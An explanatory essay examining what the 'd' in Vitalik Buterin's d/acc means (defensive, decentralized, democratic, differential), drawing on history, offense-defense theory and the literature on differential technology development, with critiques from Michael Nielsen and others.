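# What the "d" in d/acc stands for: defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential

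## What d/acc is and what its four words mean

d/acc is a program for steering technology. Its author, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, wants engineers, funders and governments to speed up the technologies that protect people, and to do it without concentrating power. The "acc" is short for acceleration. The "d" is harder to pin down, because Buterin has let it stand for four words: defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. The four often point the same way, but they need not. If one company makes the vaccine that saves a country, and no other company can supply it, the vaccine is defensive and not at all decentralized. So which of the four words does the program need, and which could it lose and still be the same program?

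### Why Buterin wrote it

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. Fortune (2023) ranked it second in the world by value and noted that he created it at 19. His d/acc program began with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. The manifesto praised faster technological progress and presented markets as the way to achieve it.

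The movement behind the manifesto was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which wants to speed up technology in general. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points from 2022, sets out its founders' reasoning, starting from physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing this. They add that planners work from crude models and poor information, while competition keeps many experiments running at once. They conclude that people should let markets find the uses of a new technology, and should hurry the whole process toward what they call the "technocapital singularity". The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to want. A commenter under the notes challenged this step with the example of a doctor who declines to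 treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

Buterin shares much of the e/acc movement's impatience. He thinks the FDA is far too slow, and he describes d/acc as a subspecies of e/acc that is "more selective and intentional". He disagrees with the movement about artificial intelligence, which he thinks could end in human extinction, and about weapons. He argues that supporting military technology in general requires believing that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

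Buterin was just as unhappy with the cautious side. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin approved of having a board that could restrain a profit-seeking company, but in practice he saw five unaccountable people who acted on secret information and would not explain themselves. He had similar doubts about proposals for a single multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI, expecting the consortium to turn into a small world government. He wrote that too many plans to save the world involved giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

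d/acc therefore had to answer two fears at once, catastrophe and tyranny. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, Buterin gave this as the reason the essay pleased both camps. The host, Rob Wiblin, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of AI doom had ever shared with approval. Wiblin also offered the unkind explanation, that everyone liked the essay because it had not chosen a side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he wanted to influence what people choose to build, as well as how fast they go. The same suspicion hangs over the letter "d". A label with four meanings can gather a coalition without settling what its members agree on.

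### How the wording changed

The 2023 essay introduces the name under the heading "d/acc: Defensive (or decentralization, or differential) acceleration". The heading leaves out democracy, but a few paragraphs below Buterin writes that the "d" can stand for many things and lists defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He suggests thinking of defense first and then seeing how the other interpretations tie in.

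Democracy fit in less neatly. Later in the essay, Buterin discusses tools such as pol.is, which helps a divided community find the statements that its opposed factions both accept, and he admits to some "shoehorning". He explains that defense protects well-meaning people from badly-intentioned ones, whereas these tools help well-meaning people reach agreement. He concedes that this is not really defense acceleration and suggests "democracy acceleration" instead. So in the founding text, at least part of what "democratic" covers is separate from defense.

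In November 2024, Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a d/acc day. The listing for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) gives the day's values as decentralization, democracy, differential accelerated progress and defensive technology. Two months later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) settled on the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

In the 2023 heading, "or" joins the words, so a project might claim the name by meeting any one of them. In the 2025 formula they are all adjectives on a single noun, so a technology or policy has to satisfy all four. Conflicts between them become a problem only under this later wording. "Defensive" has also moved from the start of the list to just before "acceleration", so it now describes what people should accelerate. In Buterin's plain version of the formula, people should build technologies that shift the offense-defense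 balance (how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend) toward defense, and they should do so without handing more power to central authorities. He sees an "inherent tie" between these two aims, because free governments do best where defense is easy.

### Four words, four questions

The four words are easier to tell apart if we ask a different question about each. A cheap indoor air filter, a fan that pushes a room's air through a screen fine enough to catch virus particles, can serve as the example for all of them. In 2023 Buterin listed air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States among the projects of Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. His 2025 essay contains a story set in 2042, in which a dangerous new virus reaches a city and most people do nothing special, relying on filters and ventilation. About 60 percent of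 people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together with the filtering, this brings the average number of new infections per case below one, and the outbreak ends within two months. The story illustrates what he hopes for and is not a forecast.

**Defensive** describes what a technology does. A defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to harm them. Buterin's test is whether a tool by its nature works better for building and protecting than for destroying. An air filter passes, since it is hard to think of a way to attack someone with one. Buterin grants that some technologies fall on both sides and that the same one may play different roles at different times, but he does not think these unclear boundaries invalidate the idea, any more than they invalidate the idea of freedom.

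A **decentralized** technology is one that no single party can switch off, alter or exclude people from. An air filter that a teacher can assemble from a household fan and standard parts is decentralized. Suppose a manufacturer sells a better filter that runs only with the manufacturer's cartridges and stops when the subscription lapses. This filter is no less defensive, because it cleans the classroom air at least as well, but the manufacturer can shut it down, and so can any government able to pressure the manufacturer.

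**Democratic** describes how people make shared decisions. A person can use an air filter without anyone's consent, but putting filters in every school requires someone to set the standard for clean air and raise the money. This is democratic, in the sense of collective decision, if residents or their elected representatives decide, but not if a ministry or a rich foundation decides alone, even if the filters are identical. Buterin often uses the word more loosely to mean free government in general. He also applies it to tools that help a group decide well, such as pol.is.

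**Differential** technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that create it. Putting filters in classrooms before the equipment for making new viruses becomes cheap is part of a differential plan. The same filters ten years later are still defensive but may be too late. Buterin credits the idea, which is older than d/acc, to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of the idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

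A person could find out whether the filter is defensive and decentralized by taking it apart and reading the manufacturer's terms of sale. To find out whether it is democratic or differential, they would have to look at the town that chose it and at what else laboratories were building at the time. This may be why people who shorten the name so often keep only "defensive" and "decentralized."

### What happens when one element goes

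In his 2025 essay, Buterin comes closest to proving that the parts belong together. He removes each one in turn and describes the philosophy that remains.

Someone could want decentralized acceleration without caring whether it is defensive. Buterin calls this being an e/acc, "but decentralized", and notes that some people who take the d/acc label openly describe their focus as offense. He allows that they may escape the particular dictator they fear, but argues that they have no answer to a world in which attack is easy. Either a catastrophe happens, or someone takes power as the protector and never gives it up. He argues that they also have no good answer to the danger that AI leaves humans as a whole without power. In the example, anyone can buy the equipment to make a virus and the schools have no filters, so after the first bad winter people would accept almost any authority that promised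 clean air. In this account, decentralization without defense undermines itself, which is a stronger objection than saying that it is unsafe. But the objection depends on the claim that easy attack ends in rule by the strongest, which Buterin asserts in this passage without arguing for it.

Buterin next considers keeping the defense but giving up "decentralized and democratic". The extreme case is a thought experiment in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He stresses that central control comes in degrees, and he counts food and vaccine makers' resistance to public scrutiny among the milder forms. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and cites Covid as evidence. Major governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization went years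 without acknowledging that the disease is airborne, and mandates set off a political backlash.

The laboratory origin of Covid is unproven, and Buterin writes only "may". The World Health Organization example is stronger and bears directly on the filter, because an authority that does not believe a virus travels through the air has little reason to clean the air. It shows that a central authority can be badly wrong, but Buterin offers no comparison to show that many independent bodies would have been right sooner.

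Last, he considers keeping decentralized defense without acceleration, which means slowing technology down or shrinking the economy. Buterin objects that the lives and wealth lost to delay are hard to overstate. He adds that restraint is unstable unless the state is totalitarian, because whoever cheats most and hides it best gets ahead. A society that stopped developing technology could keep its existing filters, but it would face whatever its less scrupulous neighbors had invented. He concedes that restraint has had some successes, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons so far, but does not expect them to last forever. His own commitment to speed is not absolute, since in the same essay he proposes temporarily cutting the world's computing power if legal liability for AI harms proves too weak.

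Buterin speaks of giving up "each of the three". The three are acceleration and two pairs of "d" words. He drops "differential" together with "defensive", and "democratic" only together with "decentralized".

The pairing does little harm in the case of "differential", because someone who favors defensive technology but won't prioritize it ends up speeding up everything, which is roughly e/acc again. "Democratic" is different, because a program without it would look a good deal like Balvi, a private fund that picks the projects, requires them to be open source so that nobody owns the results, and pays for air filtering before the next pandemic. Balvi's work is defensive, decentralized and early but involves no collective decisions, and Buterin presents it as a model. Yet he condemned the OpenAI board as "undemocratic and unaccountable". Perhaps the difference is the stakes, since a fund that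 chooses the wrong filters wastes its own money, while a board in charge of a dangerous technology puts everyone's safety at risk. The 2025 argument does not draw that distinction, so it leaves open whether the program needs democracy as such or only needs to avoid dangerous centralization.

### Other people's versions of the name

Readers interpret the "d" differently. In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder who writes as Beff Jezos, on a podcast. The description of the episode, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), expands d/acc as "defensive / decentralized acceleration". The hosts of In The Clouds' *d/acc One Year Later* count three pillars because they combine two of the words into "differentially defensive". A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), found only two scales in it, small groups against big groups and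 defense against offense. The d/acc research group's *Introduction* keeps all four words, separated by slashes. A commentator at Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, thought the "d" could just as easily mean "democratic", apparently unaware that Buterin had already included democracy in his list.

The shortest version, "defensive acceleration", has financial backing. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First took inspiration from Buterin's essay and named its program for new companies "def/acc". Its co-founder Matt Clifford calls defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. A company selling air filters with locked cartridges would fit the name "def/acc" but would not meet the 2025 formula.

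## Defensive: making attack harder so that free societies can last

Buterin asks readers to think of defense before the other three words. The obvious reason is safety. Where attack is hard, fewer people die, less wealth is destroyed and people waste less time on conflict. He thinks most people overlook a political reason, which is that open and free governments survive more easily where attack is hard. Someone who cares more about liberty than safety should therefore still want defensive technology. If Buterin is right, the other three meanings largely follow from this one.

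### From easy defense to free government

A town of five thousand people with a stronger neighbor can stay independent if a few hundred residents can hold the only road against an army. It can run its own courts and set its own taxes, and distant rulers have to bargain with it because conquest would cost more than it would bring in. If the same town stood on an open plain, where horsemen could reach it overnight, it couldn't afford to defend itself and would need a protector. The protector would tax the town to pay for soldiers, and the town would be too weak to resist. Buterin expects something similar on a larger scale wherever defense is hard: a period of "war of all against all", and then rule by the strongest.

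Buterin offers little support for the last step, but historians have offered a good deal. Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares the builders of European states to racketeers, because they charged their subjects for protection against dangers that their own wars had often created. Tilly's history also complicates Buterin's argument. Subjects who resisted taxation stubbornly enough won courts and representative assemblies in return, so some free institutions developed under protectors, in a dangerous part of the world.

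Buterin also has a nonmilitary argument linking defense to freedom, which comes from Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds projects in the Ethereum community. Gitcoin used quadratic funding, a formula that divides matching money among projects and favors those with many small donors over those with a few large ones. In the fourth round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter personalities, and people argued over whether they deserved the money. Buterin noticed that donors could reward a project but not object to one. Taken to the extreme, he wrote, the system would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round, he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, and "lots of people hated it".

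He concluded more generally that decentralized groups are fairly good at rewarding people and bad at punishing them, which is why mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government gone wrong, and why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Each threat that a community can answer only by going after someone therefore pushes it toward central authority. Defensive technology reduces the need to go after people. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. Better tools for blocking abuse and detecting scams reduce disputes over censorship, and fast vaccines weaken the case for pursuing people who spread a disease.

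This is the better of his two arguments because it applies inside a peaceful country and doesn't depend on what happened to towns on the steppe. He admits it has a limit, since nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor. A defense that people must carry all day can restrict their freedom as much as the policing it replaces.

The other meanings of the "d" seem to follow from "defensive." A community that can protect itself doesn't need a central protector, so power can stay decentralized. With no protector to obey, its members can govern themselves democratically. And if defense does this much good, people should develop it ahead of the means of attack, which is what "differential" means.

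### Mountains, islands and the steppe

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons (provinces) hold much of the power and referendums settle major questions. He credits skillful politics and mountains, and told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the mountains protected the country while the Nazis surrounded it for about four years. The mountains did help, but relying on them left the lowlands, where most Swiss people lived, thinly defended. In 1940 the Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, began pulling most of his army back into an Alpine fortress zone. The plan was to make an invasion too difficult to be worth starting. Historians also think Switzerland's usefulness to Germany as a banker and supplier helped protect it.

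His next example is Zomia, the highlands that stretch from Vietnam to northeastern India. The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott (2009) made the region famous in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Scott argued that many of the hill peoples descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labor, conscription and slavery, and were not primitives whom civilization had failed to reach. They moved their fields often and favored root crops, which can stay hidden in the ground when a tax collector comes. The historian Victor Lieberman (2010) objected that Scott overstated how much of hill society came from flight.

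The Swiss made their country hard to invade, whereas the Zomia highlanders Scott describes made themselves hard to find and gave others little reason to look for them. They were escaping the rulers who, in Buterin's account, offer protection, so Zomia fits his worry about protectors better than Switzerland does. But it is a poor model for a modern city, which can't relocate.

Buterin's contrast between islands and plains draws on Sarah Paine, a historian of strategy who distinguishes maritime powers from continental ones. As he retold her theory to 80,000 Hours, a maritime power tends to value freedom, trade and foreigners, and he gave the British Empire as an example. On the Mongolian steppe, he said, the mindset is "kill or be killed, conquer or be conquered". The German historian Otto Hintze made a similar argument early in the twentieth century. He argued that England, protected by the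 sea, could do without a large standing army and kept its parliament, while Prussia, with its open borders, built an army and a powerful bureaucracy to support it.

Buterin's cases all fit, but he chose them, and others do not fit. The sea protected Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but their military government was strict and kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. Tibet had higher mountains than Switzerland, but its nobles and monasteries held estates that bound many peasants to the land. The Cossacks, many of them runaway serfs, lived on the open steppe and elected their leaders. Switzerland's own record is mixed. A few patrician families governed Bern, which ruled the French-speaking Vaud as a subject territory from 1536 until 1798.

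Buterin's wording in 2023 partly accounts for the case of Japan. He wrote that the ideal is easy voluntary trade combined with difficult invasion, and Japan under the shoguns was hard to invade but did not have easy voluntary trade. On this view, though, safety from attack is only one of several things a free society needs. The British example raises a further doubt. The navy that kept invaders out of England also carried armies to Ireland and India, so a people who are secure and free at home can still take freedom from others.

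The classic statement of the theory of the offense-defense balance is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that only want to be safe still end up in arms races and wars. His answer was that the steps one state takes to protect itself often make its neighbors less safe. How bad this gets depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, which Jervis measured partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. It also depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where defense is cheaper and the weapons are easy to tell apart, every peaceful state can be safe at once.

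That supports Buterin's claim that small communities are more likely to survive where attack is hard. But Jervis was writing about relations between states, and a state that is safe from its neighbors may still treat its own people however it likes. The claim that security leads to liberty depends on the work of historians such as Hintze and on Buterin's own argument about punishment.

Geography protects people less than it used to. Scott warned that his account of Zomia stops applying after about 1950, because roads, telephones and aircraft let governments reach the hills. Buterin makes a similar point with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even brutal empires used to leave some places alone, because their rulers could not be everywhere or watch everyone. He thinks modern transport made distance less of an obstacle to rulers, and that AI may remove the limit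 on how many people they can watch. In the interview, he therefore advises making the world "look more like mountains and rivers", which would require technology to supply the protection that terrain used to give.

### Castles also made defense easy

Castles are a counterexample to the argument so far that defensive technology favors free communities. A stone castle can't move, and a small garrison inside can hold off a much larger force for months. Yet *The Crisis of the Twelfth Century* (Bisson, 2009) describes how castles and the armed men in them helped lords impose themselves on the peasants nearby. After 1066 the Normans built castles all over England to hold down the country they had just conquered.

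A castle protected a small group, the lord and his retainers, against a bigger one, since a lord behind good walls could defy his king. The villagers supplied labor and food for the walls and might shelter behind them in a war, but the walls also kept them from removing the lord. When siege cannon made castles easier to break in the fifteenth century, kings gained power over lords. This change favored attack, but it is far from clear that it hurt the villagers.

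Buterin wrote in 2025 that he wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He doesn't explain the difference, though a castle wall and a mountain pass both protect whoever holds them. The difference must be how many people can hold them. An Alpine valley sheltered everyone who lived in it, and the peasants who blocked the road didn't need great wealth. Castles were expensive, so few people had one.

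George Orwell reached a similar conclusion in a 1945 newspaper essay, *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks and bombers favor despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance. His examples don't fit Buterin's categories neatly, because a rifle is as useful for attacking as for defending. The same was true of Swiss infantry, as pikemen from those well-protected valleys were soon fighting as mercenaries in other people's wars. The low price of weapons may therefore explain this history better than their usefulness for defense.

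Buterin can accept most of this, and in a way he already had in 2023, when he praised technologies that make it easier to defend and, beyond that, to "defend without reliance on large centralized actors". That phrase adds a condition to defense, since castles could provide all the defense anyone wanted without spreading power. His argument still supports the reverse claim, that dispersed power seldom lasts where attack is easy. Decentralization and democracy would then depend on defense, but defense alone would not produce them.

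### Which technologies are defensive?

All of this assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Buterin sorts the field into four areas. Large physical defense includes missile shields, but he thinks its most underrated part is infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and radiation. Small physical defense means protection against disease. He divides digital defense by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they would agree quickly, such as someone emptying your account, and info defense covers cases where they may not, such as someone spreading a disputed claim about a vaccine.

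In one of Buterin's four areas, then, doubt about who is attacking whom is part of the definition. The best objection extends that doubt to the whole scheme. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, raised it two days after the essay appeared, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He liked much of the essay but expected sorting technologies into offensive and defensive to be "very tricky". Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. He tried a simple rule that calls a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill another, and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. The rule fails because a group that has a vaccine can kill people by withholding it, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. He concluded that most technologies are in some sense dual-use, meaning that people can use them to protect or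 to harm. He thought it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although people who spread falsehoods frequently believe they are doing others a favor.

Nielsen was commenting on a passage of the essay where Buterin had tried to answer this objection with his comparison to freedom, another useful idea with unclear boundaries. In that passage, Buterin classed nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral.

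The reply is good enough for some purposes, since most useful distinctions have borderline cases. A donor with a limited budget, for example, can fund only the clear cases, such as clean indoor air.

Buterin's two tests for whether a technology is defensive usually agree, but they may give opposite answers for nuclear weapons. The first test is the tool's nature, and nuclear weapons are clearly offensive because they only destroy. The second is whether the technology makes it harder to attack people, and nuclear weapons may do that, since a small country with a few missiles that an enemy can't find is very hard to conquer. Jervis treated this as a special case, in which true defense is impossible but the threat of retaliation can serve the same purpose. "Ambiguity at the edges" doesn't describe this case, because nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever built, are central to the subject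 of war and peace.

Jervis offers a narrower test that works better for ordinary weapons. Under it, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of your territory but can't enter theirs. Fortifications come close, though even they may shelter troops preparing an attack. Experts can still misjudge whether attack or defense has the advantage. Before 1914 European generals believed that attack did, but machine guns, barbed wire and trenches made attacking much harder than they expected, with enormous loss of life. The political scientist Jack Levy (1984) surveyed how scholars had used the idea of an offense-defense balance and thought it too vague to base a theory on.

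Buterin has a good answer to Nielsen's example of the withheld vaccine, though not in the passage about blurred edges. The vaccine is harmless, and the danger is that one group can refuse to share it. If any competent laboratory could make the vaccine from published instructions, no group would have that power. Nielsen's example is therefore less an objection to the word "defensive" than evidence that, as with castles, the word isn't enough by itself.

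The day after publishing his notes, Nielsen added a larger worry, that there might exist "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He thinks the only sensible protection against such a recipe may be never to discover it. In that case, d/acc would be "a good start" that misses the main long-run problem.

As his worst case for disease, Buterin asked the audience of 80,000 Hours to imagine a plague that kills 45 percent of the people it infects, with each case infecting 18 others. He thought air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut that to nine or fewer. But at nine the disease would still spread explosively, so defenders would also need early detection, nasal sprays and a vaccine that reaches people within days. This plan addresses a terrible but familiar kind of threat. If Nielsen's recipes exist, the argument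 from easy defense rests on a false premise, because no one could make defense against them easy.

### The startups that keep only "defensive"

The most prominent group to drop the other words is the startup incubator Entrepreneur First. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a London program for founders of defensive companies. Matt Clifford had just returned from advising the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helping to lead negotiations for its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He recommended the essays of both Buterin and Nielsen. Founders would get living expenses for twelve weeks. Entrepreneur First would then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of each company it backed, and another $125,000 on terms set later. Microsoft, which gives the incubator's startups cloud credits, also describes a cohort with defensive acceleration as its theme.

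Clifford says that people facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building protection against it. He argues, rather persuasively, that better protection is "close to a free lunch" whatever people think of regulation. The threats he lists include pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war.

Neither decentralization nor democracy appears in the announcement. Clifford asks founders what technologies could preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI, which is close to Buterin's concerns. He also asks what tools governments will need against terrorists and others whose means of cyberattack may become much more powerful than they are today. Buterin would want to know what else those governments might do with the tools, which the announcement doesn't address.

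Dropping the other words has a practical advantage. Investors need companies that can charge for what they make, and it is hard to charge for something anyone may copy. Balvi, Buterin's fund, insists on open source, which it can do because it gives money away. Nielsen pointed out that safety tends to be underfunded in ordinary markets and that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Clifford's program is at least an attempt to get defensive products paid for.

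His own example shows the problem with a looser definition. While reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, he remarked that the book would end happily after a few pages if the world had better missile defense. Deterrence theorists have worried about that technology for decades. Each nuclear power holds back partly because the other could strike in return, and a country with a shield good enough to stop the return strike might feel free to strike first. As the shield goes up, its rival has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early. The United States and the Soviet Union were worried enough about this to sign a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972. The name "def/acc" treats missile defense and air filters alike, even though an air filter gives the neighbors no such reason for alarm.

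## Differential: speeding up some technologies ahead of others

"Differential" is the only one of the four "d" words that is about timing, and there is a strong case that the rest of the program follows from it.

Buterin makes much of that case himself. He calls d/acc a re-branding of differential technology development and recommends a 2022 paper on the subject by Oxford researchers. He opens by arguing that the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the pursuit of profit won't correct this. As evidence, he gives two environmental examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In both examples, people chose which technologies should come sooner, and neither involves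 an attacker or a defender.

Considering the order in which technologies arrive also avoids Nielsen's objection that most technologies can both protect and harm. A funder has to judge whether having a missile shield sooner would lower the risk, given what rivals already own and what laboratories are about to produce, rather than whether the shield is defensive by nature.

### The idea before d/acc

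Nick Bostrom (2002), a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are hard to maintain because somebody will probably build any technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories. For a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment, a single violation would be enough to cause disaster. But people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom thought they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible and do more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, much of which Balvi was funding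 two decades later.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) give the fullest statement of this principle in *Differential technology development*, the paper Buterin recommends. They observe that cleaner energy already shows how timing can reduce a harm, and propose treating other risks the same way. Their principle covers three kinds of risk-reducing technology: safety, defensive and substitute. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives examples of each in a chapter he wrote alone, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, but both are parts of the car, so an air filter is a clearer example. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does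 for coal.

Only one of the three kinds is called "defensive", like Buterin's first "d". Another of Sandberg's examples falls outside that term. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. The locks make an unauthorized attack less likely, but they don't protect anyone from an attack the government has ordered. They also show how much timing matters within a single project. The military resented the locks, took years to install them properly, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often fail when engineers add them late.

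The paper later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), with the principle renamed to match. Buterin also thought the idea needed a better label.

### Four years without a defense

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and the defense against it in year 14. The risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year between the two, and zero before and after. These numbers are invented. The chance of getting through all four years without a catastrophe is 0.98^4, or about 92.2 percent, so the gap carries about a 7.8 percent chance of catastrophe.

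| What changes | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Defense comes four years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Danger comes four years later | Year 14 | Year 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Each moves by two years | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Both come four years sooner | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 | 7.8% |
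| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 4.0% |

Delaying dangerous technologies works just as well as speeding up defensive ones. Someone could accept the whole argument for differential development and campaign only for moratoriums, so "differential" by itself doesn't support the "acc" (acceleration) in d/acc.

The last row partly supports the e/acc position, because doubling the speed of everything halves the time people spend exposed. Bostrom used a similar argument for developing superintelligent AI before advanced nanotechnology. He expected the AI to speed up nanotechnology so much that it would shorten the period between the first dangerous machines and the defenses against them. But doubling the speed of everything would also bring the danger five years earlier, when governments had done less to prepare.

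The example assumes that people can build the defense before the dangerous technology exists. If the defense takes four years of studying that technology, delaying the technology also delays the defense, and the gap stays the same. Scientists can't make a vaccine matched to a virus until they have seen it, but people can install air filters in advance, because filters catch particles whatever the virus. This favors defenses that work against a whole class of threats.

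Sandberg's clearest example of such a defense already under way is against quantum computers, which could eventually break most of today's encryption. Mathematicians know enough about what these machines could do to design codes that should resist them before anyone has built one powerful enough to be a threat. But the codes would be too late if they arrived at the same time as the machine, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once it exists.

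### Reasons to prefer speed

Buterin's preference for speed depends on other premises, including his belief that delay causes deaths, since many dangerous technologies are also useful. Sandberg adds the practical reason that threatening a research field's funding provokes resistance, whereas new funding generates excitement. He also thinks speeding things up leaves researchers freer to choose what they work on.

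His best argument comes from the unilateralist's curse, a problem he and Bostrom had analyzed with a colleague. When many independent groups can each do something harmful, such as releasing a dangerous organism, one group's misjudgment is enough for it to happen. If ten laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. The same arithmetic helps when many funders can each support a protective technology. If each of ten funders has only a 30 percent chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 97 percent. These figures too are invented, but they show why restraint needs nearly everyone to agree while protection can start with one willing donor. The differential argument is therefore also an argument for having many independent funders.

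Bans on technology have a mixed record. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, and the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. But governments agreed in 1977 not to use weather modification as a weapon, and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg concludes that bans work best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can impose and enforce the ban. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Nielsen is more hopeful, noting that people have given up asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer even though whole industries profited from them.

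d/acc began with only half of the older idea. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on an online forum, observes that Buterin puts more weight on accelerating defense than on slowing offense, whereas Bostrom and his successors stressed both. In 2025 Buterin largely accepted this criticism, which had reached him from people working on AI safety. They told him that his plan might do if powerful AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. He admitted that his first essay had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals.

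### Which technologies are risky, and who decides

Unlike in the invented example, real forecasters often don't know which technology is the danger. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces so they would not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks forecasting is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy released by an atomic bomb, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are too varied to predict.

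Technologies that protect some people can harm others. In *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, a reader about to start the 2022 paper noted that a heavy SUV protects its passengers by shifting danger onto people in smaller cars, and that a flood barrier can increase erosion on neighboring land. A town that ranked technologies only by its own residents' safety might speed up both.

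The sharpest disagreement is over superintelligent AI. In 2002 Bostrom placed it among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help with many other threats and people would eventually have to face its dangers anyway. Buterin fears it more than any other technology. Both want risk-reducing technologies developed first, but they disagree about which technologies those are, so the same principle leads them to opposite conclusions.

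Bostrom wrote that how much control people have over the pace of technology "depends on how we define 'we'". His recommendations favor strong governments. He thought progress that helps attack and defense equally was good when it happened in "countries we identify as responsible", because it widens their lead over possible enemies. He wanted people to pursue surveillance vigorously, partly because it makes rules easier to enforce. He also thought countries should be ready to use force, as a last resort, against any country that refused to join controls on a technology that could destroy the world.

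Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, which rules out much of what Bostrom proposes. Bostrom's policies legitimately apply the differential principle, so d/acc can reject them only by appealing to "defensive", "decentralized" or "democratic". The word "re-branding" therefore understates the difference between d/acc and the differential principle.

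### Who pays for the defense

In the example, someone has to finance the defense before year 10, while no customer has faced the danger yet. Even afterwards, much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid, since vaccinating one person also protects their neighbors. In 2002, Bostrom called reducing these risks a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, and he wanted an international system for sharing its cost.

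Nielsen noted that Buterin never specified in the 2023 essay how markets should change. Nielsen gave a price on carbon as an example of the kind of change he meant. Nielsen (2024) then restated the whole challenge of controlling dangerous technology as one of bringing a liberal society's institutions, including the market, into line with differential development.

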